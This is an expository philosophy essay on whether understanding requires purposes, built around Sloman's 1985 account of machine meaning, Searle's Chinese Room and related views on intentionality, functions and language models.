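# Does understanding require purposes? How a plant uses oxygen and how an agent uses symbols

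## What the question asks and where it comes from

Philosophers of mind and language ask what it takes for a sign to mean something to the person, animal or machine that uses it, and whether that user must have purposes. People use words and maps to do things such as order a meal or find a street, so it is natural to suppose that nothing could use a symbol with understanding unless it had aims of its own. But the word "use" does not always imply an aim, since a plant uses oxygen and few people would say that it is trying to achieve anything.

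The comparison with plants comes from Aaron Sloman's *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985). Sloman, a philosopher then working on artificial intelligence at the University of Sussex, asked whether a computer could attach meanings to its own symbols, or whether the symbols had meaning only for the people who read its output. He defined a language, very roughly, as a system of symbols that some agent uses in relation to a world, which can be as small as the inside of a computer's memory. He added that the agent need not have goals or purposes, even though the word "used" might suggest them. His example was a plant, which "'uses' water in photosynthesis without having any explicit goal, or purpose".

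The 1985 sentence is about water, and the oxygen version does not appear in that paper. The oxygen example makes the same point with a different process, since plants consume oxygen in respiration but consume water and give off oxygen in photosynthesis. Sloman worded the water sentence cautiously. He put "uses" in inverted commas and denied the plant only an *explicit* goal, so a biologist who thinks that roots and leaves are for something can still accept it. The example shows that "use" need not imply a goal, but a plant does not use water as a symbol. For the further claim that something can use a symbol without a goal, Sloman relied on computers.

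Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier connected use and purpose much more closely. *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness* (2025) collects remarks from across his work, including one from his first book, the *Tractatus*, that a sign nobody uses has no meaning. *From the Notebooks to the Investigations and Beyond* (2025) gives several translations of another *Tractatus* remark, in which Wittgenstein refers to purpose instead of use and calls signs that fulfil no purpose "logically meaningless". In a later manuscript, he describes the sense of a sentence as its purpose. He is arguing against the idea that this sense lies in a picture in the speaker's mind. On that view, a written order to hand over a cow would lose its sense unless an image of a cow went with it.

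Wittgenstein and Sloman appear to disagree, but how far they do depends on what counts as a purpose. Wittgenstein ties the *Tractatus* remark about unused signs to Occam's maxim, the rule against needless extras. An unused sign in this sense is one that has no function in the notation. Requiring a sign to have such a function is a weaker demand than requiring its user to have a goal in mind.

### Three kinds of use

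When a plant respires, its cells take in oxygen, which accepts electrons at the end of a chain of reactions that releases energy from sugar. The plant needs the oxygen itself, and nothing in this process stands for oxygen, so there is nothing in it to understand or misunderstand.

A computer uses a memory address as a stand-in for a location in memory. The address is a string of ones and zeros that does not resemble the location. When the processor sends it to the memory circuits, they select that location and return its contents. The machine can also copy the string, compare it with another, or add one to it to get the address of the next location. Sloman explains reference in causal terms, without mentioning goals. On his account, a symbol refers to an object, for a given machine, if it makes the machine's activities relate to or involve that object.

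A traveller who reads a map to reach a station has the station in mind before she opens it. She uses only the parts of the map that help her get there, and she puts it away when she arrives. If it shows a footbridge that the city has demolished, she will see at the river that the map is wrong and look for another way across.

The plant and the traveller differ in two ways at once, because she has both a symbol and a goal and the plant's respiration involves neither. Most of the dispute is therefore about cases like the computer, which has something that looks like a symbol but, in the simplest machines, doesn't represent a goal to itself.

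### Grades of purpose

"Purpose" covers several things of different strength. The weakest, *bare use*, is hardly purpose at all. It means that one thing contributes causally to what a system does, as oxygen does in a leaf.

A *function* is what a part is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because hearts that pumped kept their owners alive, which is why there are hearts now. The usual explanation is that a part's function is the effect for which evolution, learning or a designer selected it, and nobody needs to have that effect in mind. A function also sets a standard that the part can fail to meet, as a heart does when it pumps badly but not when it thumps quietly. The oxygen in the leaf has no function on this account, though the enzymes that consume it do.

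A *represented goal* is a state of affairs that a system represents and that guides its behaviour towards bringing it about. One example is the traveller's arrival at the station. Another, in a thin sense, is the finished tower for a program that holds a description of the stacked blocks and searches for moves that would build it.

The block-stacking program would run just as well if its goal were to knock the tower down. The traveller may care about arriving, perhaps because she is on her way to see a sick parent. Caring about a goal is a further idea, and it does not follow from representing one. Sloman drew much the same distinction. He noted that planning programs in 1985 already formulated goals in a simple way but lacked a major component of human understanding, namely that "what we understand matters to us".

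Scientists who study brains and neural networks face the same ambiguity. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representations, and separated four claims researchers might make about an internal state. The state may carry information about the world. That information may be useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It may be in a format that other parts of the system could easily use. And the system may actually use it, meaning the state causally affects what happens downstream.

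Their example of usefulness is a rat in a maze. Fine detail about the texture of the walls is useless to a rat looking for food but becomes useful when the rat wants a place to climb out. Usefulness in this sense depends on goals by definition. Actual use, as Baker and colleagues define it, requires only a causal role, so it is close to bare use. A brain could hold information that its owner needs, in a readable form, and never act on it, so information can be useful without being used. Someone who says that meaning depends on "use" may therefore mean that it requires a goal or only an effect. The review does not choose between these notions of representation, and its authors doubt that even they could all agree on one.

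### Being about something and intending something

A *symbol* is a structure, inside or outside a system, that the system can store, compare and act on, and that may stand for something. Its *content* is what it is about, or the state of affairs it describes. A *representation* is a state that has content and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate.

Unlike mere traces, representations can be inaccurate. The encyclopedia entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the difference with measles. Given the usual background conditions, if Colleen's spots mean that she has measles, then she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has it. Philosophers call the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. Thoughts are like the sentence in this way, since people often think things that are false.

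Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something, which is broader than intending to do something. A memory of Paris and a fear of spiders are both about something, but neither is a plan. The word comes from a Latin phrase for aiming a bow, which misleadingly makes "every thought is about something" sound like "every thought aims at something". Whether the first claim leads to the second is part of the dispute.

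Some things are about other things only because people treat them that way. A red octagon means "stop" to drivers, and "%" means "per cent", by conventions that could have been different. This is *derived* intentionality. *Original* intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. Human thoughts are the standard candidate, because a person can think about stopping at a crossroads without any convention about octagons. Sloman (2002), in *Getting meaning off the ground*, credits the two terms to the philosopher John Haugeland and uses them to state the view of John Searle, who held that computers, like books and calculators, have only derived intentionality. For engineers, the distinction raises a design problem, which *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) describes as producing reference and meaning inside an artificial agent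 without that meaning being "parasitic on human interpretation".

The contrast may be less clean than it looks. Two years before his paper on understanding, Sloman joined a conference panel, recorded in Sloman, McDermott and colleagues (1983), *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols*. There the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a robot that sees a car approaching. Its sensors put the expression CAR-COMING into a formal system, the system infers SHOULD-DO (JUMP), and the robot jumps. McDermott claimed that the robot's symbols refer to the world if they have an interpretation under which the sensors usually deliver truths, the inferences tend to lead from truths to truths, and the robot tends to do what its instructions say. One could interpret CAR-COMING as "rice pudding present", but on that reading the machinery no longer works correctly.

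On this account the interpretation plays no part in running the robot, and McDermott calls it an analytical tool. That sounds like derived intentionality, but an onlooker can't choose the pudding interpretation, because the robot's own interactions with cars rule it out. None of the three tests refers to what the robot wants. They may still depend on an unstated goal, since "should jump" follows from "car coming" only if the robot should avoid being run over.

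### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Does understanding require purposes?" can be a question about states, about utterances or about whole systems.

Applied to states, the question is whether a state needs a purpose in order to have content. The example of a photograph suggests that it does not. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a picture is a photograph of Judy, and not of her identical twin Trudy, because Judy played the right causal part in producing it. Resemblance cannot explain the difference. The picture would still be of Judy even if the photographer had meant to photograph Trudy. But a theory that relies on causation alone has trouble explaining mistakes. If both dogs and badly lit foxes cause a certain brain state, the theory has to explain why the state means *dog*, and is wrong about the fox, when it could mean *dog or fox* and be right every time.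 Some theorists appeal to functions, and others to normal viewing conditions or the way some causal laws depend on others. The entry reports no agreement on which of these works.

For utterances, the question is whether words need a speaker's intention to mean anything. Paul Grice held in 1948 that a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience through their recognising that intention. This *communicative intention* is a demanding kind of purpose because it is partly about another person's mind. But Grice did not say how intentions get their content, so one can accept his account of speech and still believe that thoughts have content without any purpose.

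Another question is whether a system needs goals of its own to understand. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) shows how this differs from the question about content. It discusses experiments in which artificial agents interact until they share a vocabulary, with each word connected to an object. The paper argues that this may settle what the words refer to, but that it leaves the agents unaware of how important those objects are to their goals. Someone might accept this distinction and add that understanding needs only reference, or might insist that an agent to which nothing is important understands nothing.

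A *language model* raises all three questions. It is a neural network that developers train to predict text. They show it a passage, compare its guess at the next word or part of a word with what follows, and adjust the network to make the right continuation more likely. Usually they then train it further with rewards. The model writes whole answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the developers adjust the network to favour answers that score well. Suppose such a model writes that the station is closed. One can ask whether anything inside the model is about the station, whether the sentence means anything if there is no speaker behind it, and whether the model understands the sentence if it has no reason to travel. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

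### Six positions

The main answers differ in how much purpose they demand, and also in what they demand it for.

- Sloman holds that symbols can have a simple kind of meaning through what they do inside a system, with goals coming in only for richer kinds of understanding.
- Searle holds that real meaning belongs only to minds, and that a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who use it.
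- Grice and his followers hold that words mean what they do because of speakers' communicative intentions.
- Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and others hold that functions are enough, so that a state can be about something because of what evolution or learning selected it to do.
- Another group holds that nothing understands unless it has something at stake, so that things can go well or badly for it.
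- Daniel Dennett holds that we ascribe meanings and purposes together, when treating a system as having beliefs and desires helps us to predict what it will do.

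## The view that symbols can be used without purposes

Sloman wrote his 1985 paper to counter the charge that a computer is only a more active filing cabinet. A filing cabinet holds information without understanding it. Copiers and card-sorters do more with their contents, but they don't understand them either. Sloman wanted to say what a computer has that these devices lack.

Sloman thought that how a machine produces its behaviour matters, as well as whether its output is convincing. A programmer with extraordinary foresight could guess every question a group of testers would ask and store an answer to each. The machine would pass the test by looking up the answers, but would fail at the first question the programmer had missed. Sloman set out to describe understanding as an engineer might, by listing what a system must be able to do and asking what machinery could do it.

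Many AI programs of the time handled an English sentence by translating it into an internal notation. This doesn't explain what makes the internal notation mean anything, and translating it into another notation only raises the question again. At some point the machine must have symbols that it does not need to translate. Sloman looked for them where the symbol and the thing it refers to are both inside the machine, because the link between them can then be simply causal. He conjectured that more sophisticated kinds of reference are possible only on this basis.

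### A list of conditions instead of a definition

In Sloman's notation, a user U uses a language L to refer to things in a world W. U can be a person, an animal or a machine, and L can be any system of symbols, including a set of maps or a programming language. Sloman listed typical conditions for U to use L with understanding, but did not define it. He held that different combinations of these conditions give different concepts of understanding, none of which is the right one.

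The table follows his order and gives his verdict on the computers of 1985. An "ordinary" computer here is one that runs no AI programs.

| Condition | Does an ordinary computer meet it? |
|---|---|
| L has simple symbols, and rules for building complex ones out of them | Yes, though the rules of machine code are very simple |
| U associates some symbols with objects in W, and others with properties, relations or actions | Yes |
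| Some of the objects are abstract, such as numbers | Yes |
| What a complex symbol expresses depends on its parts and on how they fit together | Yes, in many computer languages |
| U can examine, compare and change the symbols themselves | Yes |
| Some symbols express "if" | Partly: the simplest languages have conditional commands but no conditional assertions |
| By examining W, U can tell true formulas from false ones | Yes for its own internal states, though its checking of arithmetic needs more analysis |
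| U can detect errors in what it has stored and correct them | No, but some AI programs for vision and planning do something like it |
| U can use the same symbol to ask, to instruct or to assert | Partly: low-level code asks and instructs, but usually has no way to say "make this true" |
| U can infer new formulas from old ones | No, but AI programs do it in a restricted way |
| U can extend L | Many computer languages allow it, but the forming of deep new concepts was some way off |
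| U can use symbols to formulate goals, or to represent possibilities when planning | No, but AI planning programs do simple versions |
| Individuals can communicate in L | Sloman set this aside as irrelevant to his question |

Computers meet some of these conditions more clearly than animals do. A computer can copy a symbol or test whether two symbols are equal, but Sloman did not know whether any animal other than humans can treat its internal symbols as objects in this way. He thought that a machine's use of numbers comes close to that of a young child, whose number words are at first just a memorised sequence used for counting.

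Goals appear only near the end of the list. An ordinary computer meets several of the earlier conditions, and Sloman concluded that it attaches a primitive type of meaning to its own symbols.

### A machine with numbered cells

Four short formulas state what this primitive meaning is. They concern reference to things, commands, numbers and facts.

- S refers to O, for U, if S makes U's activities relate to or involve O.
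- S denotes action A, for U, if S makes U do A.
- S refers to a number, for U, if S belongs to a class of symbols that U handles in the way characteristic of counting and adding.
- S means, for U, that P is the case if, in certain contexts, S causes U to do certain things only if P is the case.

Take a machine whose memory consists of numbered cells, each of which holds a number. Cell 7 starts at 0, and the machine runs this program:

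1. Add 1 to cell 7.
2. If cell 7 exceeds 5, stop.
3. Go back to step 1.

After the first pass, cell 7 holds 1, which does not exceed 5, so the machine makes another pass. It stops on the sixth pass, when the cell holds 6.

The "7" in this program refers to a cell, because it makes the processor use that cell and no other. If someone changes the "7" in step 1 to "8", the machine adds to cell 8 and never stops, since step 2 still tests cell 7, which stays at 0. The "5" refers to a number, because the machine compares it with the results of counting. "Add 1 to" denotes an action the machine performs whenever it reaches those symbols. "Cell 7 exceeds 5" means what it does because the machine stops only if cell 7 does exceed 5.

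None of this depends on a human reader. If a misprint in the manual gives 7 as the address of the printer, people who trust the manual will be wrong about the machine, which will go on adding to the same cell. Engineers chose the wiring and could have made "7" select a different cell, but once they have built the machine, their opinion of what "7" means has no effect on what it selects.

Sloman's claim is narrow, however. If a gallery attendant started the program and wrote beside it, "Cell 7 is the number of visitors," that meaning would exist only for the people who read the note, because nothing in the machine's workings involves visitors. The meaning would be derived in the way Searle says all computer meaning is.

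The machine has no represented goal. It will stop at 6, but it holds no description of that outcome and does not look for a way to reach it. Whether it also lacks a function is less clear, because engineers designed its address circuits to select cells. The example therefore shows that reference can occur without a represented goal, but not that it can occur without a function. In his 2002 slides, Sloman denied that function in this historical sense matters. He held that how machinery came to exist is irrelevant to what it does now, so a similar system produced by random events would support the same states. He asserted this more than he argued for it, and philosophers who explain content by functions deny it.

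### Where purposes come in

The expression "cell 7 exceeds 5" works as a question in the small program, because the machine checks whether it is true. A program that stored facts could record the same expression as an assertion. A planning program could treat it as something to achieve and search for a way to make it true, perhaps by adding 1 six times or by copying a 9 from another cell. Sloman writes these roles as "lookup(S)", "store(S)" and "achieve(S)", and remarks that the role depends on how the expression is used, while its form and content stay the same.

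This gives him a reason to place goals late in the list. A program can't have the goal of achieving S unless S already has a content, because otherwise there would be nothing in particular for it to achieve. Having a goal is then one of several things a system can do with a content, alongside asking and recording. The argument is not conclusive, because someone could reply that what a system does counts as asking or recording only if the system does it for a purpose.

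A program can also have a goal without caring about it, as the block-stacking program does. Sloman thought information could matter to a machine only if the machine had its own desires, preferences, likes and dislikes, and he described the parts that could produce them. Suppose a robot is minding a small child who heads for the stairs. Something in the robot has to produce the goal of getting there first, although nobody has given that order. Sloman calls a module that creates or modifies goals a *motive generator*. The robot also needs a *motive comparator* to decide whether stopping the child comes before finishing the washing-up. Full flexibility requires machinery that can produce new generators and comparators. People show this flexibility when they start worrying about the ingredients on food labels after a child's first allergic reaction.

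The design came from earlier work. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) argued that emotions arise when a motive, or the triggering of a motive generator, disturbs the processes that other motives have produced. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) later stressed that human beings have several independent sources of motivation, so their goals cannot all derive from a single top-level goal. On this view, mattering involves a good deal of machinery that a single instruction such as "maximise the score" would not supply.

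Sloman also used this machinery to answer the objection that a computer can only have its programmer's desires. He argued that a machine whose desires and preferences had developed through years of experience would have motives that no programmer had given it. Unlike the computers of 1985, it would use symbols for its own purposes.

Sloman then asked whether a machine without all this really understands. He answered that it could understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but that nobody could entrust it with work that needs creativity and drive, such as managing a large company or looking after children. So purposes separate two kinds of system that both understand something. Sloman still gives purposes a large role, since he says that a machine that does not distinguish beliefs from desires, plans and suppositions cannot assign meanings in the way that people do. Someone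 who thinks that understanding requires purposes could accept all of this and add only that the word "understanding" refers to what people do.

### Reaching the world outside

The note about visitors shows that the small machine cannot refer to anything beyond its own memory and the numbers it counts with. A robot would need to refer to cars and people, and any thinker may need to refer to dinosaurs, which nobody can sense or act on. Sloman begins explaining how this is possible with axioms.

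A set of axioms can give new words a partial meaning by limiting what the words could refer to. His 2002 slides use the example of projective geometry, where any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. Someone who had never met the words "point" and "line" could learn a good deal from these axioms, including that the words do not refer to teacups and saucers. But the axioms do not settle which word refers to points and which to lines. If one swaps what the two words refer to and adjusts the word for the relation between them, each axiom turns into the other, so both remain true.

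A robot's vision program may contain no axioms, but its data structures and procedures can play a similar role. Suppose the robot has an internal model of a cup on a table and uses it both to steer its hand and to predict what its touch sensors will register. In most environments, the predictions would be wrong. The model could be about only those environments where they would be right, such as a room with a cup in the right place. Sloman describes these as the possible environments that could "coherently close the feedback loops".

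This does not require direct contact with a thing. He imagined one machine with cameras, mechanical arms and a terminal, and another with most of the same program but only the terminal. Like a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen, the second machine can think about the same world by learning from others. Someone blind from birth can attach meanings to colour words that are not very different from a sighted person's, because much of the meaning comes from connections with ideas they share, such as surface, edge and pattern.

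Symbols still need some causal link if they are to refer to particular things, such as the Tower of London. Without one, a thinker could think only that some possible world contains a building of a certain kind. The link can run through other people or through fossils. In the slides, Sloman calls it *tethering*, as opposed to the "grounding" of symbols in sensory experience. On the grounding view, a concept starts from experience of examples, whereas Sloman thinks it starts from a structure of connected ideas and becomes more definite through contact with the world.

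He accepted that some vagueness always remains and thought science depends on it. Physicists could not have turned Newton's concept of mass into Einstein's if the earlier concept had been complete.

Sloman suggests in the slides that an organism's concepts of space depend on its sensors, the actions it can take, how it processes information, and the kinds of goals it can have. A midge and a person may therefore understand space differently. On this view, goals help determine which concepts a creature has, but Sloman does not make them a condition for having concepts at all.

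### Two related theories

In the conference panel recorded by Sloman and McDermott, McDermott approached the same problem in terms of interpretation. He applied three tests to the car-dodging robot: *input soundness* for its sensors, *inferential soundness* for its reasoning and *output soundness* for its movements. He expected every robot to have a "standard sound interpretation" that satisfies all three.

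Suppose the gallery has a turnstile, each turn makes the machine run the first two steps of its program, and the machine locks the gate when it stops. "Cell 7 is the number of visitors" now begins to pass McDermott's tests, because the count is usually right and the gate locks when there are more than five visitors (assuming that nobody leaves). "Cell 7 is the number of umbrellas in the building" fails on a dry day. But "cell 7 is the number of times the turnstile has turned" passes as well as the visitor reading does. If a father carries his daughter through, the machine has made a mistake on the visitor reading but not on the turnstile reading. McDermott admitted that a sound interpretation probably has many "unimportant variants" and put the matter aside, but the choice between these two determines whether there has been an error.

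McDermott differs from Sloman over what an interpretation is. Sloman says that the machine itself attaches meanings to its symbols. McDermott says that the robot has no access to the meanings, because anything inside it that was supposed to contain them would just be more symbols. He thought the same was true of people, who only seem to themselves to be in direct touch with what they think about. His example is a man who comes home after twenty years on a desert island and hears everyone blaming someone called Reagan for their troubles. At first the man knows only the name, but he picks up some facts, sees Reagan on television, and begins to feel that he knows who Reagan is. According to McDermott, the man has only accumulated information and never formed a special connection to Reagan. Sloman's four formulas, like McDermott's three tests, leave out what the user wants, although Sloman's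 fuller account does include goals and desires.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, revived the part of this approach that deals with connections between ideas. Critics had said that a model trained only on text can't have meanings because it has no contact with the things that words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill replied that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its *conceptual role*, or how it relates to other concepts. The idea is older than language models, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) credits the version they use to the philosopher Gilbert Harman.

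Their main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small square of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps of glass or sell them online, and ants might use scents as stamps. People would recognise a new kind of stamp without having surveyed all the possible ones, because they know roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. People can also understand "perpetual motion machine", which refers to nothing. In logic, a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way.

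Piantadosi and Hill argue that text could teach such roles because people's concepts shaped it. They point to studies in which models trained on text alone recovered much of the structure of human colour space, with similar colours close together. Other work found that a few examples of how words match the world were enough to align a model's structure with the real one. This second result looks much like tethering, where a structure is in place first and a few links fix what it is about.

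They go further than Sloman, though. He required some causal link before symbols could refer to particular things, while they treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role. The geometry example counts against relying on relations alone, because a pattern of relations can be internally complete and still fit the world in two ways. A text-trained model does have the kind of causal link Sloman allowed, through the people who wrote the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a similar idea as a separate reply to the sceptics, that a model may inherit reference from the linguistic community whose writing it learned from.

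Piantadosi and Hill agree with Sloman about purposes. They say that the models of 2022 lacked, among other things, knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words, and they suggest that experience of acting in the world may lead to the richest and most human-like understanding. Such experience would enrich meanings that the model already has, just as learning that water is H₂O enriched the meaning that "water" already had for people.

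*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that human concepts get their roles from sensing, moving and "normative practices", so the patterns a model learns are only shadows of meaningful language. The objection is stronger for "heavy" than for "prime number", and the example of the person blind from birth weakens it even for "red". Sensing and moving are also not the same as having goals. The appeal to normative practices comes closer to requiring purposes, because people who correct one another's words are trying to get something right.

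### Do the formulas let in too much?

When someone turns a key in a door, the key makes the door's activity involve the lock. By Sloman's formula for reference, then, for the door, the key refers to the lock. A respiring plant raises the same problem. Oxygen sustains the reactions that break down sugar, so it makes the plant's activities involve sugar. Oxygen would then refer to sugar, and the contrast between using oxygen and using a symbol would disappear.

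Philosophers have raised objections of this kind against similar definitions. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) discussed the computer scientist Allen Newell's definition, which says roughly that X designates Y, relative to a process, if the process's behavior depends on Y when it takes X as input. Ramsey replied that when he drinks a cold beer, what his digestion does with it depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his earlier meal. *Representation Re-construed* reports another of Ramsey's cases, in which a gun's firing pin "represents" whether someone has pressed the trigger. Ramsey used it against theories that count any reliable detector as a representation, but it also fits Sloman's formula for facts, since the pin makes the gun fire only if someone has pressed the trigger.

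The formula for actions has the same weakness, which matters more here because Sloman thought commands are the basic kind of meaning in computers. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a state which reliably causes one specific behaviour is a mere "trigger". When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but the firing does not represent the command "contract". For Ward, a state that shapes what a system does is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours as conditions vary.

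By this test, the instruction "add 1 to cell 7" looks like a trigger, since it produces the same operation every time. The planning program's instruction to achieve "cell 7 exceeds 5" looks like a representation, because the program can achieve this by adding or by copying. If Ward is right, commands begin to have content at about the point where a system begins to represent goals, and Sloman placed the start of meaning too early. Ward's argument covers only states that direct behaviour, so it does not settle whether a state that describes the world needs a goal to have content.

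Sloman has a partial defence, because he never offered the formulas as complete definitions. He wrote that we can tell that U uses S to refer to O if we find that "some significant subset" of his conditions holds. Whether something is a symbol also depends on how the rest of the system handles it. In Sloman's sense, the system must be able to store and compare it, as the small machine can with the address "7". A door can't do this with a key, and a plant keeps no token of oxygen that it could later use to find sugar.

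This rules out the key and the oxygen, but the answer now depends mostly on the list of conditions, and Sloman does not say how many of them are enough. The lock on a hotel room compares a code on the guest's card with one in its memory and opens only if the two match. It stores and compares structures, but it infers nothing and may be unable to build one code out of others. Sloman would probably say the lock meets a few of the conditions a computer meets, and that asking whether the card "really" refers to the room is a waste of time.

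### Whether a cluster is an answer

Sloman says there are many kinds of understanding, some with purposes and some without, and he declines to say which of them should be called understanding. Someone who asks whether understanding requires purposes may feel that this avoids the question.

Ramsey, too, says that "representation" covers a cluster of features, and cites psychological research suggesting that people sort things more by their similarity to typical cases than by definitions. He expects every tidy definition to have counterexamples. But he also warns against settling a question by changing the meaning of its words. For example, one could "prove" that machines are conscious by defining consciousness as electrical activity. He proposes looking closely at what an internal state does and then asking whether people would recognise it as representing something.

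Sloman's account holds up better against this warning than his critics might expect. He describes what each kind of system can do and lets readers see how far it resembles a person. He also claims that a system can have symbols with rules of combination, reference to its own parts, counting and tests of fact before it has any goals, and this claim could have been false. The small machine supports it, at least for goals that a system represents, if one accepts that the machine's addresses are symbols. An employer could also use his remark about the slavish servant to decide which jobs to withhold from a machine that has no motives of its own.

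The remaining question is whether such machines *really* think or feel. He calls this ultimately an ethical question, which requires "a practical decision on how to treat the machines of the future" rather than a discovery about them.

Sloman infers from the variety of people, animals and machines that no single condition is necessary for understanding. This doesn't follow, because a cluster of conditions can include a necessary one. Games differ in almost every way, yet it may be true that nothing is a game unless someone plays it. Critics can agree that the small machine does everything Sloman says it does and still hold that it understands nothing, because it lacks a feature that all understanding requires. Searle thinks there is such a feature, and so do the philosophers who say that a creature must have something at stake. Sloman's list of what a system can do without either feature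 doesn't establish that the system understands.

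## The view that real meaning belongs only to minds

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that computers completely lack intentionality, which understanding requires. He held that brains produce intentionality and that no program can do so by itself. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories well in English, less well in French, worse in German and not at all in Chinese. But he said that his car and his adding machine understood nothing, and that his argument needed only such clear cases.

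### A thirsty man and a thirsty lawn

Searle compares three statements in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). The first is that he is thirsty because he has drunk nothing all day. The second is that his lawn is thirsty because it has had no water for a week. The third is that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

The first statement is true because Searle has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. He calls the aboutness of such a state *intrinsic*, his word for original intentionality. (Daniel Dennett denies that even human thoughts have original intentionality.) The French sentence really is about thirst, but its intentionality is *derived* from the people who use it to express their thoughts.

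Searle describes the lawn as though it were thirsty because the grass is in a condition in which he would be thirsty himself. The lawn has only *as-if* intentionality, which is not a kind of intentionality. The metaphor is harmless unless someone takes it literally.

He calls it a metaphor partly because the alternative would put minds everywhere. If behaving as though it had a goal gave a thing a goal, a falling stone would want to reach the centre of the earth. This shows that some things that behave as though they had goals don't have them, but not that only conscious things do. A root can grow around an obstacle, whereas a stone that lands on a table stays there.

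His other reason is that biologists no longer need wants to explain what a plant does. Before Darwin, people could say that a plant turns its leaves to the sun because it wants to survive. Biologists now explain the turning by a hormone, auxin, and add that plants that turn are more likely to survive. Survival is then an effect of the turning.

Searle treats functions in the same way. The heart causes blood to circulate, and calling this its function adds only that we care about survival. If we cared only about the thumping noise, we would have a different idea of heart disease. He therefore denies that a function is a weak kind of purpose that exists without a mind. Philosophers who explain content by functions have to show that he is wrong about this.

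Tools differ from lawns because somebody made them for a purpose. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and Searle thinks this comes naturally because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". When a computer prints "4" as the answer to a sum, the figure's meaning is derived from its users, who take it to stand for a number. People who say that the computer *knows* the answer are only speaking as if it did.

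Words get their meaning from minds as well. In *Meaning*, a chapter of *Intentionality*, Searle (1983) points out that many animals perceive things and act intentionally, and that some have beliefs and desires, although perhaps only humans have language. He proposes to define what speakers mean in terms of these older, non-linguistic states. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains that, on his theory, a speech act takes its conditions of satisfaction from a mental state, so a statement is true under the same conditions as the belief it expresses.

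### The Chinese Room

In 1980, Searle argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands a story. He had in mind programs such as those of Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most people say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

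He tested this view by imagining himself doing the computer's job.

1. Some people lock him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is only squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which shapes to hand back.
4. Without telling him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the shapes he hands back answers.
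5. In time he follows the rules so well, and they write them so well, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from those of a native speaker.

His captors also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, even though he has done everything with the Chinese that a computer running the program does. He concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either, because it has nothing he lacks.

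Searle adds that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get them wet. Sloman replies that understanding might be more like calculation than like a rainstorm, since a machine that simulates a calculation in enough detail has done the calculation. He also notes that a simulated tornado can't make anyone wet, but people can deal with a robot much as they would with a person, by giving it orders or learning from it.

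### What the man in the room wants

The man in the room has purposes. He wants to follow the rules, he presumably wants to get out, and if his captors punish mistakes, he will care about handing back the right shapes. He uses the Chinese symbols for a purpose, but he doesn't understand them. So having goals, and even using a symbol to pursue them, isn't enough for understanding that symbol.

His goals would have to connect with the symbols in the right way. When he answers in English, he is trying to tell someone what happened to a hamburger, whereas in Chinese he is trying to match shapes. But suppose he notices that someone brings him a sandwich whenever he hands out a particular squiggle. Once he can use that squiggle to ask for food when he is hungry, he has begun to understand it, at least as a request.

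He was hungry before he made this discovery, so hunger alone did not give him the understanding. He also needed to know what the squiggle does, and knowing that is already a way of understanding it. It is therefore hard to explain understanding by adding a purpose to a symbol, because the purpose seems to help only someone who has learned how the symbol relates to it.

The story can't show whether purposes are *necessary*. That would take a user of symbols who wants nothing, and the man always wants something.

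### The system and the robot

At Berkeley, Searle heard the reply that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's critics could say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand something too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

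In his argument from memorising, Searle infers that the system doesn't understand because it is part of a man who doesn't, but a part can do things that the whole does not. A cell in the man's skin can divide in two without the man dividing. Asking him in English whether he understands Chinese tests only the part of him that speaks English. Asking in Chinese doesn't settle the question either, because a good enough program would produce the answer "yes" whether or not anything understood. Searle therefore comes close to assuming what he has to prove, which is the fault he found in the systems reply.

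The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, gives the computer a body. It could see through a television camera and use arms and legs to walk about and hammer nails. Searle observed that anyone who adds these causal relations with the world has already conceded that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot or intend to move its arm.

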